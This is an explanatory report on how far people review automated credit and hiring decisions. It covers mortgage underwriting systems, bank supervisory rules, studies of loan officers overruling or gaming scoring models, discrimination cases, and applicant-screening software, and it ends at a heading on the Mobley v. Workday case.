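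If DU still returns "Refer with Caution", the lender "may" underwrite the loan manually, provided that Fannie Mae buys manually underwritten loans of that type. A lender that has no manual underwriters, or doesn't want to pay them for this, can choose not to. Fannie Mae gives lenders the same option when DU rates the risk acceptable but the loan breaks another rule, although a larger down payment may then be enough to fix the problem.

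A manual underwriter considers largely the same factors as Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated system, including the borrower's equity in the property, credit history, savings and income, and how the risks add up. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) requires the lender to document the assessment, the evidence behind it and the final decision. It recommends DU to lenders who want a "more precise or definitive recommendation" and describes DU as the standard for judging the risk of every mortgage that Fannie Mae buys. Fannie Mae therefore permits manual underwriting but apparently does not consider it better than DU.

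Manual underwriting also exposes the lender to more risk. When lenders sell a mortgage, they promise that it meets Fannie Mae's rules, and they may have to buy it back if it doesn't. Loans that DU approves can qualify for a limited waiver of some of these promises. If serious errors in a credit report caused the referral, the lender can underwrite the loan manually, but Fannie Mae excludes such loans from the waiver. The lender then carries a liability that it might have avoided if the report had been accurate. This gives it a reason to get the credit agency to correct the report first, or to turn the borrower away.

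The FHA is stricter. It is part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and insures lenders against borrowers' defaults. Its scorecard, TOTAL, returns "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, an underwriter whom the lender has registered with the FHA must underwrite every "Refer" case, and a lender may not accept or deny an FHA mortgage "based solely" on TOTAL's assessment. HUD's *II.A.5.d. Final Underwriting Decision (Manual)* (2016) makes that underwriter ultimately responsible for the decision. The underwriter has to examine debts, income and assets, calculate the share of the borrower's income that payments will take, and document any compensating factors (strengths that offset a weakness).

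An applicant whom TOTAL refers is therefore better off than one whom DU refers, at least on paper. But the ban covers only TOTAL's assessment. A lender can set its own minimum credit score above the FHA's, and the ban does not obviously stop it from refusing everyone below it.

The FHA also sends some automated approvals to a person. HUD's *II.A.4.a. Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) lists "Accept" results that the lender must downgrade to manual underwriting. Under an earlier rule, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013), lenders had to underwrite a loan manually if the borrower's credit score was below 620 and debt payments took more than 43% of income. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, explains that this applied even when TOTAL, the FHA's scorecard, had accepted the loan. In effect, the FHA didn't trust its scorecard with these borrowers. "Refer" cases already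 went to an underwriter, and the rule added human review only for approvals that could cost the FHA money.

### Lenders that automate almost everything

Upstart is an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks and investors. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for the second quarter of 2026, gives the share of fully automated loans as 91%, one percentage point lower than a year earlier. A personal loan counts as fully automated if Upstart required no human involvement from the borrower's first rate request to the payout. For car loans and loans secured on a home, the measure covers only the steps up to approval, because some local rules require a person to act before the lender pays out.

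This figure is a share of loans made, so it excludes everyone whom the software refused. In the same quarter, only 19.7% of the rate inquiries that Upstart considered legitimate led to a loan. The rest include inquiries from people who declined an offer and from people who never got one, and Upstart doesn't publish how many of the refusals a person looked at. Human involvement in the remaining 9% of loans doesn't necessarily mean that an underwriter reconsidered the risk. Much of it may be staff checking documents, since Upstart links automation mainly to verification and to keeping fraud low.

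*UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Upstart fully automated just over a quarter of its home loans in the first quarter, compared with about 91% of all its loans. The gap doesn't prove that Upstart's staff exercise more judgement on home loans, because someone also has to value the property and register a legal claim on it.

MYbank, a Chinese online bank for small businesses, has long advertised loans that take three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no human involvement. Fintech News Singapore reports that the bank uses AI in credit risk management and cash-flow forecasting. The advertised claim is weaker evidence than an audited percentage, and neither source gives the share of refused businesses whose applications a person read.

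### Inside German banks

Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin (HIIG) interviewed people involved in German lending to find out who intervenes and when. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a traffic-light system that many banks use. Applications rated green are approved, those rated red are rejected, and those rated yellow go to a risk analyst, who reads the file and makes the final decision.

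Before any of this, a front-desk employee may help the customer fill in the form and avoid mistakes. These employees can see the score but have no authority to change a clear result, though they can bring an unusual case to someone who does. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage. A caseworker looked at their situation, found it understandable and told the adviser to process the application manually.

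In this example, a person found a problem that the score could not show, because a temporary fall in income looks like a permanent one in the data. But the parents got their review because their adviser happened to ask for it. For someone who applies online without an adviser, a red result would probably end the application.

HIIG also found that some employees didn't know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI, and that staff often lacked information about how the system reached its results. The researchers warn that such employees may accept its recommendations uncritically (automation bias) or question them too much (algorithm aversion). Both are easier to understand if nobody has told the analyst what the software can and can't take into account. One input, the SCHUFA score, has since become easier to explain. Huertas (2026) reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications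 for financial services firms* that the new score uses 12 published factors instead of about 250, though lenders can keep using the old scores until the end of 2028.

HIIG concludes that human expertise is still indispensable in lending. The interviews support only the narrower conclusion that analysts have information the software lacks and sometimes use it. The case study didn't compare how loans approved by analysts and loans approved by the software turned out, and people who review loans for a living have an interest in believing that review is necessary. The researchers also note that employees' prejudices about an applicant's circumstances can distort the assessment.

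### What bank supervisors require

Bank supervisors have their own reasons to care about human judgement. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank can use its own models to calculate the capital it needs if its supervisor gives permission. The models sort borrowers into risk grades, and a riskier grade generally requires more capital.

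Article 174 of the regulation requires such banks to complement their statistical models with human judgement and oversight. Staff must review the grades that the models assign, look for errors caused by the models' weaknesses, and consider relevant information that the models leave out. The bank must also document how it combines human judgement with the models' results. Under Article 172, the bank must define in advance when staff may override a grade and who approves the override. It must also record each override and analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person responsible.

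This analysis comes close to measuring what each reviewer adds, but it can't cover applicants the bank refused. The articles also concern the borrower's risk grade and don't require a person to read each application before the bank accepts or refuses it.

Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination, which have applied since June 2021, a bank that uses automated models for credit decisions should understand their methods and limitations, check its data for bias, and have procedures for overriding the models and escalating cases to more senior staff. Each bank decides which cases to override or escalate. The guidelines also cover consumer protection, but much of this is about checking that borrowers can afford the loan, which protects them against wrong approvals.

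American supervisors ask for less, and in 2026 they began asking for even less. Their 2011 guidance told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track the results. It warned that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant the model needed rebuilding. The three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't discuss overrides of individual decisions. It still recommends that banks compare a model's predictions with what happened and have independent experts with enough standing to force changes examine the model, but these checks concern the system as a whole.

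The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative AI and software that applies fixed rules with no statistical basis, such as a rule that rejects everyone under 18. A scorecard derived from repayment data can count as a model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

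These capital and model rules exist mainly to keep banks solvent. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from a model, and its examples include financial losses and errors in financial statements. A bank that refuses someone who would have repaid loses a little profit, but the refusal doesn't threaten its survival. A bank could satisfy its supervisor with underwriters who check only approvals, which wouldn't help refused applicants.

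### Reasons without a reviewer

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must also state the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Neither the Act nor the rule gives applicants a general right to have a person examine the application. The FHA's requirement applies only to loans under its insurance programme.

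Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that combines credit scoring with human judgement must take its reasons for a refusal from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score led to the refusal, the lender must name factors that the software scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an underwriter then refused, the lender must name factors that the underwriter considered. A careful applicant might be able to tell from the reasons whether software or a person made the decision, but "too many recent credit enquiries" could come from either. An applicant who spots an error in the reasons can send the lender a correction and ask it to reconsider, but federal credit law doesn't require the lender to have a person handle that request.

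### Why lenders drop review

If neither supervisors nor credit law require a person to read refusals, the lender will compare costs. Suppose it considers having someone check every application that the software refuses. In the long run this pays if

e·d·V > (1 − e)·s·L + c

Here e is the share of refusals that are wrong, meaning the applicant would have repaid. The reviewer reverses a wrong refusal with probability d and a correct one with probability s, and each review costs c. As before, V is the profit on a good loan and L is the loss on a bad one. The left side is the profit from reversing wrong refusals, and the right side is the loss from reversing correct ones plus the cost of the review.

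The figures below are invented. In both columns, 10% of refusals are wrong (e = 0.1), and the reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong refusals (d = 0.4) and 0.5% of the correct ones (s = 0.005).

| Per refused application | Small loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on a good loan (V) | £300 | £6,000 |
| Loss on a bad loan (L) | £2,000 | £20,000 |
| Cost of a review (c) | £15 | £100 |
| Expected gain, e·d·V | £12 | £240 |
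| Expected cost, (1 − e)·s·L + c | £24 | £190 |

The lender loses £12 on each small-loan refusal it reviews and gains £50 on each mortgage refusal, although the reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. For the small loan, the reviewer's time costs £15, which is more than the expected gain, so the lender would lose money even if the reviewer never approved a bad loan.

However, the mortgage result is sensitive to how often the reviewer reverses right refusals. If the reviewer reversed 1% of them instead of 0.5%, the expected cost would rise to £280 and the review would no longer pay for itself. The result also assumes a reviewer who is exceptionally good at telling wrong refusals from right ones, correcting 40% of the wrong ones while reversing only 0.5% of the right ones.

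If 10% of the refusals in a group are wrong, nine in ten of those applicants would default, so the group is far below the cut-off. Wrong refusals are much more common closer to the cut-off. With the same reviewer, checking small-loan refusals starts to cover its cost once about 19% of them are wrong. This also helps explain why lenders keep a referral band, a range of scores near the cut-off that a person reviews, and automate the rest.

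But borderline applicants are also harder to tell apart. Suppose 80% of a group of refused small-loan applicants would have repaid, and a less skilled reviewer approves 40% of those and 20% of the others. The expected gain is £96 and the expected cost £95, so the lender barely breaks even. Whether it keeps the review band then depends on its underwriters' skill, which it may never have measured.

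The calculation omits the applicant's own loss from a wrong refusal. Someone who can't borrow to repair a car may lose a job, or borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. In the small-loan example, the review corrects 4 wrong refusals in every 100 refused applications and costs the lender £12 per application, or £300 for each wrong refusal corrected. If a wrong refusal costs the applicant more than £300, the review is worth its cost to the lender and applicant combined, leaving aside the harm to the few people who get a loan they can't repay. The lender will still drop the review, because the lender pays the whole cost and the applicant gets the benefit.

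## What happens when loan officers overrule the model

Few lenders publish anything on how well their underwriters perform, but researchers have obtained internal records from several. These researchers all face the same difficulty because nobody sees how the software's decision would have turned out once an officer has changed it.

### A Chinese lender that brought its officers back

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Its officers decided every application until 2020, and software decided them all from 2021 to mid-2023. Then the company brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

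The software draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The officers approved an average credit line of 161,846 yuan where the software recommended 126,947, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers eight more months to repay. The software had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved.

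Chen and colleagues put the company's average profit per loan at 13,153 yuan with the loan officers' changes, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan it would have made by following the software. The changes reduced the profit on 43% of the loans.

The 61% covers only approved loans, so it is not the rate at which officers overruled the software. Because of China's privacy law, the company keeps no records of refused applicants, so the data omit every case in which officer and software both refused. If there were 2,000 such refusals for every 1,000 approved loans, the officers would have overruled 610 of 3,000 recommendations, or about 20%. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the software approves, so the study is almost entirely about officers being more generous than the software.

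The estimated gain depends on how Chen and colleagues calculate the profit the company would have made without the officers. They scale each borrower's actual borrowing and repayments to the amount the software recommended. If the software recommended refusing a loan, they assume the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but they keep the actual borrower's repayment record. Their calculation therefore omits the main benefit of a refusal, which is avoiding a borrower who will fail to pay.

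Much of the gain also comes from lending more. The officers approved 27% more credit than the software recommended but earned only 9% more profit. Their profit was about 8.1 yuan per 100 yuan of credit, compared with 9.5 on the software's terms. A lender with money to spare would prefer the officers' loans, but one short of funds might not.

Bad loans also cost this lender unusually little. Its collectors contact a late payer's relatives and business associates, and China has no personal bankruptcy, so the company nearly always recovers the principal. Generous lending looks profitable under those conditions. Borrowers who should have been turned down bear much of the cost, and the profit figures don't include their share.

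### What an officer can know that the model doesn't

If officers add value because they have private information, they should add more value on loans where they have more of it. Chen and colleagues tested this using the notes officers must write to justify each decision. One officer explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation that was now finished. Another recorded that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business.

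On average, the officers added profit worth 0.2% of the amount borrowed. Their contribution was about 0.5 percentage points higher on loans where the notes mentioned family support, and about 0.4 points higher where the notes explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow. These are correlations, and an officer may write more about a loan that already looks good. But the problems with the average affect these differences less, because an error in the reconstructed profit matters here only if it is related to what the officer wrote.

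*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an older experiment that tested the effect of private information by giving some lenders more freedom to use it. The researchers worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers, such as manufacturers, that sell on credit. Its model predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit line. In November 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended line. The other half saw the recommendation as before.

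The suppliers with the slider moved further from the model but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the others, and fewer of their invoices went to debt collectors.

Random assignment addresses the problem of unseen outcomes, since the suppliers without the slider show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. However, the experiment doesn't compare people with a machine, because suppliers in both groups were already deviating from the recommended line by an average of 62% before it began. The slider only added to their existing discretion.

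The improvement came entirely from private firms with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that were on social media. Costello and colleagues infer that the model could already use public information about those firms, and that the suppliers' own knowledge mattered only where there was no such information. They did not preregister these subgroups, though an algorithm that searches for the most affected groups identified similar ones. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

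Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made repayment worse. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers knowingly took more risk to win business. They report that orders grew 68% more among suppliers with the slider, a surprisingly large effect for a tool that left total credit unchanged. The order data cover each supplier as a whole, so it is unclear whether the risky customers placed the extra orders. If the explanation is right, though, some overrulings that look like mistakes when judged by repayment were sensible commercial decisions.

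### A few good corrections

Tian Lu of Arizona State University and colleagues ran an experiment at a microloan company in which evaluators decided each application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. *The Power of Disagreement* reports that the final decisions were better than both the evaluators' first decisions and the algorithm's. In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gain came from a small number of cases. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

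The useful disagreements tended to come when the algorithm's recommendation conflicted with the factors it highlighted, for instance when it recommended refusal although those factors looked favourable. A reviewer can notice this without private information about the borrower. Reviewers can therefore add value in a third way, besides having private information or better judgement, but this depends on what the software shows them.

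*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a page summarising this group's experiments, reports that disclosing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators who had rich information about the applicant and hurt those who had little. In a related experiment, evaluators reduced defaults when they had both large amounts of information and explanations, but neither alone improved on the algorithm's decisions. A plausible reading is that evaluators with little information may simply be persuaded by an explanation because they have nothing to check it against.

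Lu also told ASU News that the collaboration cut wrong refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. An experiment can support such a claim if the lender funds the loans that evaluators turn down, but ordinary lending data can't.

Some of the information people rely on may be getting worse. In another of the group's experiments, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a large language model. When 15% to 30% were, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults didn't rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications became so alike that evaluators put in less effort and grew more cautious, yet they approved more people who defaulted. Officers who meet applicants are better protected against this than those who only read a statement.

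### Car loans with and without people

The strongest evidence against human underwriting comes from a large American car lender. In 2013, the lender introduced software that could decide applications without an underwriter, and randomly assigned each application to the software or its staff. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) uses about 2 million of these applications, which led to 140,000 loans.

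The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and borrowers defaulted on them 6.8% less often, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The loans also carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more.

Many of the loans were still running when the study ended, and the researchers had to estimate how those would finish. The gain was nearly the same among the 18,887 loans with complete outcomes, so the estimates don't seem to explain the result. Random assignment made the two groups of applications alike, but the two groups of loans can differ because staff and software approved different people and dealers accepted different offers. The study shows which process produced better loans, but not which one wrongly refused more people, because the researchers couldn't observe how refused applicants would have repaid.

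In this experiment, the software and the underwriters worked separately, so nobody overruled the software. The results still help explain bad decisions to overrule a model, because the researchers could see where the underwriters went wrong.

The staff's loans were worst just below a loan-to-value ratio of 125%, meaning a loan a quarter larger than the value of the car. Above that ratio, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Car dealers invite several lenders to bid for a customer's loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower had the most room to offer a low rate just under 125%. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the staff's, and its profit advantage rose from about 10% to 28%.

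Staff also did worse on complicated loans. The journal version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that they did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans, but that their results worsened as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed fairly stable. A lender that refers its hardest cases to underwriters might be sending them the ones they handle worst.

This seems to contradict Costello and colleagues, who found that discretion helped most with the customers about whom least was known. But the two studies define hard cases differently. Jansen and colleagues call a loan complex when its outcome is difficult to predict, as with applicants who combine low credit scores with high debts. A supplier may have dealt with an obscure customer for years, whereas the car lender's underwriter mostly has the dealer's paperwork, which the software also has, and applying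 more judgement to it doesn't produce new information.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications* describes research on American lenders that hire loan officers in low-wage areas to handle applications from expensive cities. Local knowledge is supposed to justify a loan officer's discretion, but these officers don't know the distant markets and needlessly refuse applications as a result.

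### What officers are paid for

An officer with useful information may still have reasons to ignore it. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a lender that switched loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and defaults rose by 28%.

The Zhejiang company put its officers under similar pressure by showing everybody's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. An officer who had fallen behind contributed about 0.7 percentage points less profit per loan. The loss was about 1 point when the officer and borrower came from the same province. Any better information the officer had from sharing a home province was worth less than the loss from favouritism. Either loss is several times the average gain of 0.2 points.

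In July 2024 the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on how many loans they approved and half on how many of their recent loans had defaulted. Notes about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains than before, and the penalty for a shared home province largely disappeared. But the officers also seemed to trust the software less, and they did worse at busy times, which they hadn't done in the first half of the year. Being held responsible for defaults apparently made them work harder on decisions, including some they should have left unchanged.

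That interpretation relies on rough measures. Chen and colleagues treat an officer's request for documents that the software has already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion, though a careful officer might make the same request to check for forgery. Their other sign is that officers did particularly badly with borrowers who had loans elsewhere, but this could equally be because such cases are difficult. Still, one officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model", citing more than ten years' experience.

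*Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) independently supports the finding on tiredness. It examined loans at a large American credit union, a bank owned by its members. Loans in which officers had used soft information, which is hard to put into a database, turned out worse if the officers were busy, or if it was just before a weekend or close to a national holiday. So the same note about a borrower's character can help or mislead, depending on the state of the officer who weighs it.

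Pay can also change what people want to know. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as lenders using an AI's predictions. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even at the expense of profit. When their own bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The experiment did not use bank staff, but a bank that ties bonuses to defaults might see similar behaviour.

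### Changing the inputs instead of the decision

Loan officers who aren't allowed to overrule a model's score can sometimes change the data that go into it. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined almost 250,000 consumer loan applications at a bank that paid its officers by volume. The bank's model used only hard information, such as income, and left officers no formal room for judgement, but they still manipulated the ratings.

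Loan officers worked around the model by trial and error. When an application failed, an officer changed some of the details and ran it again. Berg and colleagues show in an earlier version of the study that officers ran more trials when an application fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. Applicants just below the cut-off are almost identical to those just above it, so a sudden difference in the number of trials must come from the cut-off rather than the borrowers. When the bank moved the cut-off, the extra trials moved with it.

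Some repeated entries are honest corrections, which Fannie Mae encourages, but those should make the final score more accurate. Berg and colleagues found that loans were more likely to default when officers had entered the applicant's figures more times, as one would expect if officers were picking whichever figures passed. The test covers only loans that the bank made, and it can't show whether the changes to any single application were honest.

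A bank that monitors only its overruling rate will miss officers who change an applicant's details to get a passing score. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 300 of them score below the cut-off. For 60 of those 300, officers adjust details such as income until the applicant passes. The bank's records show 760 passing scores and 760 approvals, with 240 failing scores and 240 refusals. The overruling rate is zero, although staff changed the outcome for 6% of the applicants. If 25 of those 60 borrowers default, the records will show the defaults as the model's errors. If developers later retrain the model on these records, it will overestimate how often people who really have the incomes the officers entered default.

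If loan officers change an applicant's details until the model gives a passing score, the remedy is to keep a record of every attempt, not only the last. The bank can then compare first and final scores, and look for officers whose applicants cluster just above the cut-off. It can also check the entries against payslips. These checks are not difficult, but a bank won't run them unless it suspects a problem. Tightening the rules on overruling the model gives officers a stronger motive to change the entries instead.

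### Mortgage refusals and race

The studies above measure the quality of review by profit or defaults, but a reviewer could do well on both and still treat some groups worse than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on reducing discrimination from AI, states that most overrulings by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. It cites a single source for this, and the studies above are too mixed to support such a general claim. But researchers can use American mortgages to examine whether overrulings favour advantaged groups, because lenders run most applications through underwriting software before their staff decide.

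*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers applications from 2009 to 2015. Lenders that dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers attributed at least 740,000 rejections to discrimination by loan officers. They reasoned that because government-backed companies guaranteed the loans, the lenders gave up safe profits by refusing them.

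That argument depends on the applicants being comparable. If minority applicants' files had weaknesses that the researchers couldn't see, those weaknesses would explain some of the extra refusals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) could check for this in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* because their confidential data included both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision.

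The software receives no information about race, but it approved minority applicants less often, mainly because they tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. These and other recorded risks explained most of the difference in lenders' refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues then used the software to detect risks missing from their own data, since it uses more of the file than they had. If it still approves two groups at different rates after the researchers have allowed for every risk they can observe, the file must contain other risks that differ between the groups. They found such risks, which explained at least part of the remaining gap.

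Loan officers' prejudice probably accounts for less than 1 to 2 points of refusals in recent years. This estimate improves on earlier ones, but the study compares decisions only with other decisions, not with repayment, so it can't show that either the software or the lender was right to refuse. Software that isn't given an applicant's race can also penalise people for low scores caused by past discrimination. And the study covers only people who applied, so it misses anyone an officer discouraged from applying.

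A 2021 draft by Bhutta and colleagues reports that lenders often set tougher standards than the software. So when mortgage lenders depart from its recommendation, they often refuse someone it would have accepted, the reverse of what happened in Zhejiang. The difference makes sense because the Chinese company recovers nearly all of its money, while an American lender may have to buy a bad mortgage back.

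Mortgage lenders seem much less willing to overrule the software in the applicant's favour. García and Garriga (2026), in *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation*, found that refusals jump by 7.5 percentage points when an applicant's debt payments pass 50% of income. The jump appears with Fannie Mae's software but not with that of its competitor Freddie Mac. Borrowers on either side of the line are nearly the same, and those above it who get a loan pay only 0.03 points more interest. If underwriters regularly used their freedom to approve applicants above the line by hand, the jump would be far smaller. García and Garriga estimate that it pushes 40,000 households a year into more expensive loans.

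### Cases in which discretion was the alleged harm

American authorities have also brought cases in which they treated staff discretion as the source of discrimination. The best-known cases involve the finance companies of Honda and Toyota, which lend to customers through dealers. The finance company calculates an interest rate from the borrower's credit risk, and the dealer may then charge a higher rate and keep part of the difference. On a five-year loan of $20,000, raising the rate from 5% to 6.5% costs the borrower about $830.

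The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice alleged that dealers had used their freedom to mark up loans to charge Black and Asian borrowers, among others, more than white borrowers with similar credit. Honda's finance company settled in 2015 and Toyota's in 2016. Both agreed to compensate borrowers and limit dealers' mark-ups. Neither admitted the allegations, and no court ruled on them because the cases never went to trial. The statistics were disputable because car lenders don't usually record race, so the authorities had to estimate it from borrowers' names and addresses.

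These cases concerned the price of a loan, not its approval, and the people with discretion worked for dealers. The mark-up is still an unusually pure example of overruling, because the risk-based rate already reflected the borrower's credit and dealers could raise it without knowing anything more about the risk. Elsewhere, the best defence of discretion is that the person deciding may know something about repayment that the model doesn't, but that defence hardly applies here.

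Replacing staff with a model may not remove their judgement from lending decisions if the model is trained on their past decisions. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had trained its underwriting model on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by staff and had failed to test whether the model disadvantaged particular groups. Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations.

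In the microloan research, human evaluators favoured women. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* reports that algorithms trained on those evaluators' decisions were less biased than the evaluators, and that the algorithms improved further when the researchers removed the human bias from the training data.

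## Which job applicants reach a person

A lender that turns away a good borrower loses the profit on that loan. An employer with one vacancy loses little by overlooking a good applicant, as long as another good one makes the shortlist. Employers therefore have even less reason than lenders to review the applicants their software screens out, and reading every application would take a long time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 13 applications per offer, and popular jobs attract far more.

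### From the application form to the shortlist

The employer writes the screening questions. If someone ticks the wrong box about a forklift licence, the application goes no further and normally no recruiter opens it. The employer still has the application and could check it, but nothing prompts anyone to look.

Next, software parses the CV, sorting job titles, dates and skills into fields. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. A machinist might write "CNC" where the advertisement has "computer-controlled machine tools". If the software doesn't connect the two, the parsed record will lack that skill, and a recruiter would have to open the CV to notice.

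The software then compares the parsed skills with the job description. Workday's customers can switch on Candidate Skills Match, a feature that grades applicants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit against Workday, lists the possible results as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" and "unable to score". A recruiter who sees "unable to score" at least knows that the software has failed, but a misread CV can also come back as "low", which doesn't reveal the error. A recruiter who filters for "strong" and "good" won't see applicants with either result.

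Applicants ranked too low for the recruiter to reach sometimes get a second chance. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Fetch, a feature that shows recruiters people who applied for earlier vacancies, though software again chooses whom the recruiter sees.

Some employers add an automated interview, in which applicants answer set questions on camera and software scores the answers. Watching 200 ten-minute recordings would take 33 hours, while watching the ten with the highest scores takes less than two. An applicant may get a low score because of a stammer or a bad microphone. Any viewer would recognise the cause, but an employer who watches only the top recordings won't see it.

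It is hard to tell how many applicants employers drop in these ways. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a CV-writing service, in which half of employers said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before any human review. "Up to 50%" could mean as little as 1%, and the figure leaves out applications that no tool rejects but nobody reads.

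### What a recruiter can catch in the top 50

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that 50 of them would do well. The software ranks everyone, and the recruiter reads the top 50 applications.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50, read | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Other 950, not read | 30 | 920 | 950 |

The ranking is useful because it puts 20 suitable people in the top 50, while a random order would put only two or three there. A recruiter who judges all 50 files correctly will not interview any of the 30 unsuitable people. But the review cannot correct the ranking's other mistake, which was to place 30 suitable people below the top 50, where the recruiter does not see their files.

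Reviewing the top 50 applicants at four minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, and reviewing the other 950 would take another 63 hours. The employer would gain almost nothing from the extra time because it already has 20 good candidates for one job, but the 30 people it missed would gain a chance of getting the job.

A fair-minded recruiter can also pass on a bias in the ranking without noticing it. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are women, and they are as well qualified as the men, but the top 50 contains 40 men and 10 women. If the recruiter shortlists half of the men and half of the women in the top 50, the shortlist has 20 men and 5 women, so male applicants are still four times as likely as female applicants to be on it.

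An employer could estimate how many suitable applicants it is missing by reading a random tenth of the unread files. In this example, those 95 files would take a little over six hours to read and contain about three suitable people, which suggests about 30 among all the unread files. Three is a small number to extrapolate from, so the employer would need to repeat the check over several vacancies.

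### Evidence from banks and factories

Public information about particular employers mostly consists of customer lists. AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc* names the bank Morgan Stanley and the drug and chemicals manufacturer Bayer as customers of Eightfold, which sells software that scores candidates. A customer list doesn't show which jobs a company uses the software for, or whether its recruiters read low-ranked applications.

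Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, applied for a job at the computer manufacturer Hewlett Packard while working there on contract. According to his complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the required qualifications mirrored those for the work he was already doing. He was rejected the next month. A recruiter could have read his application in that time, but the example doesn't show whether anyone did.

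These examples concern office and technical work, or don't specify the job. There is little evidence on how factories hire machine operators and assemblers. Manufacturers in the OECD survey mostly used AI for production and maintenance, and many plants recruit through temporary-work agencies, whose software may screen applicants first instead of the plant's.

Ranking probably also matters less for many factory jobs. A plant that needs 300 production workers and receives 400 applications will take most applicants whatever their rank. The rest are rejected because of their answers to screening questions about shifts, licences and work permits, and recruiters are least likely to see those rejections.

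### Mobley v. Workday

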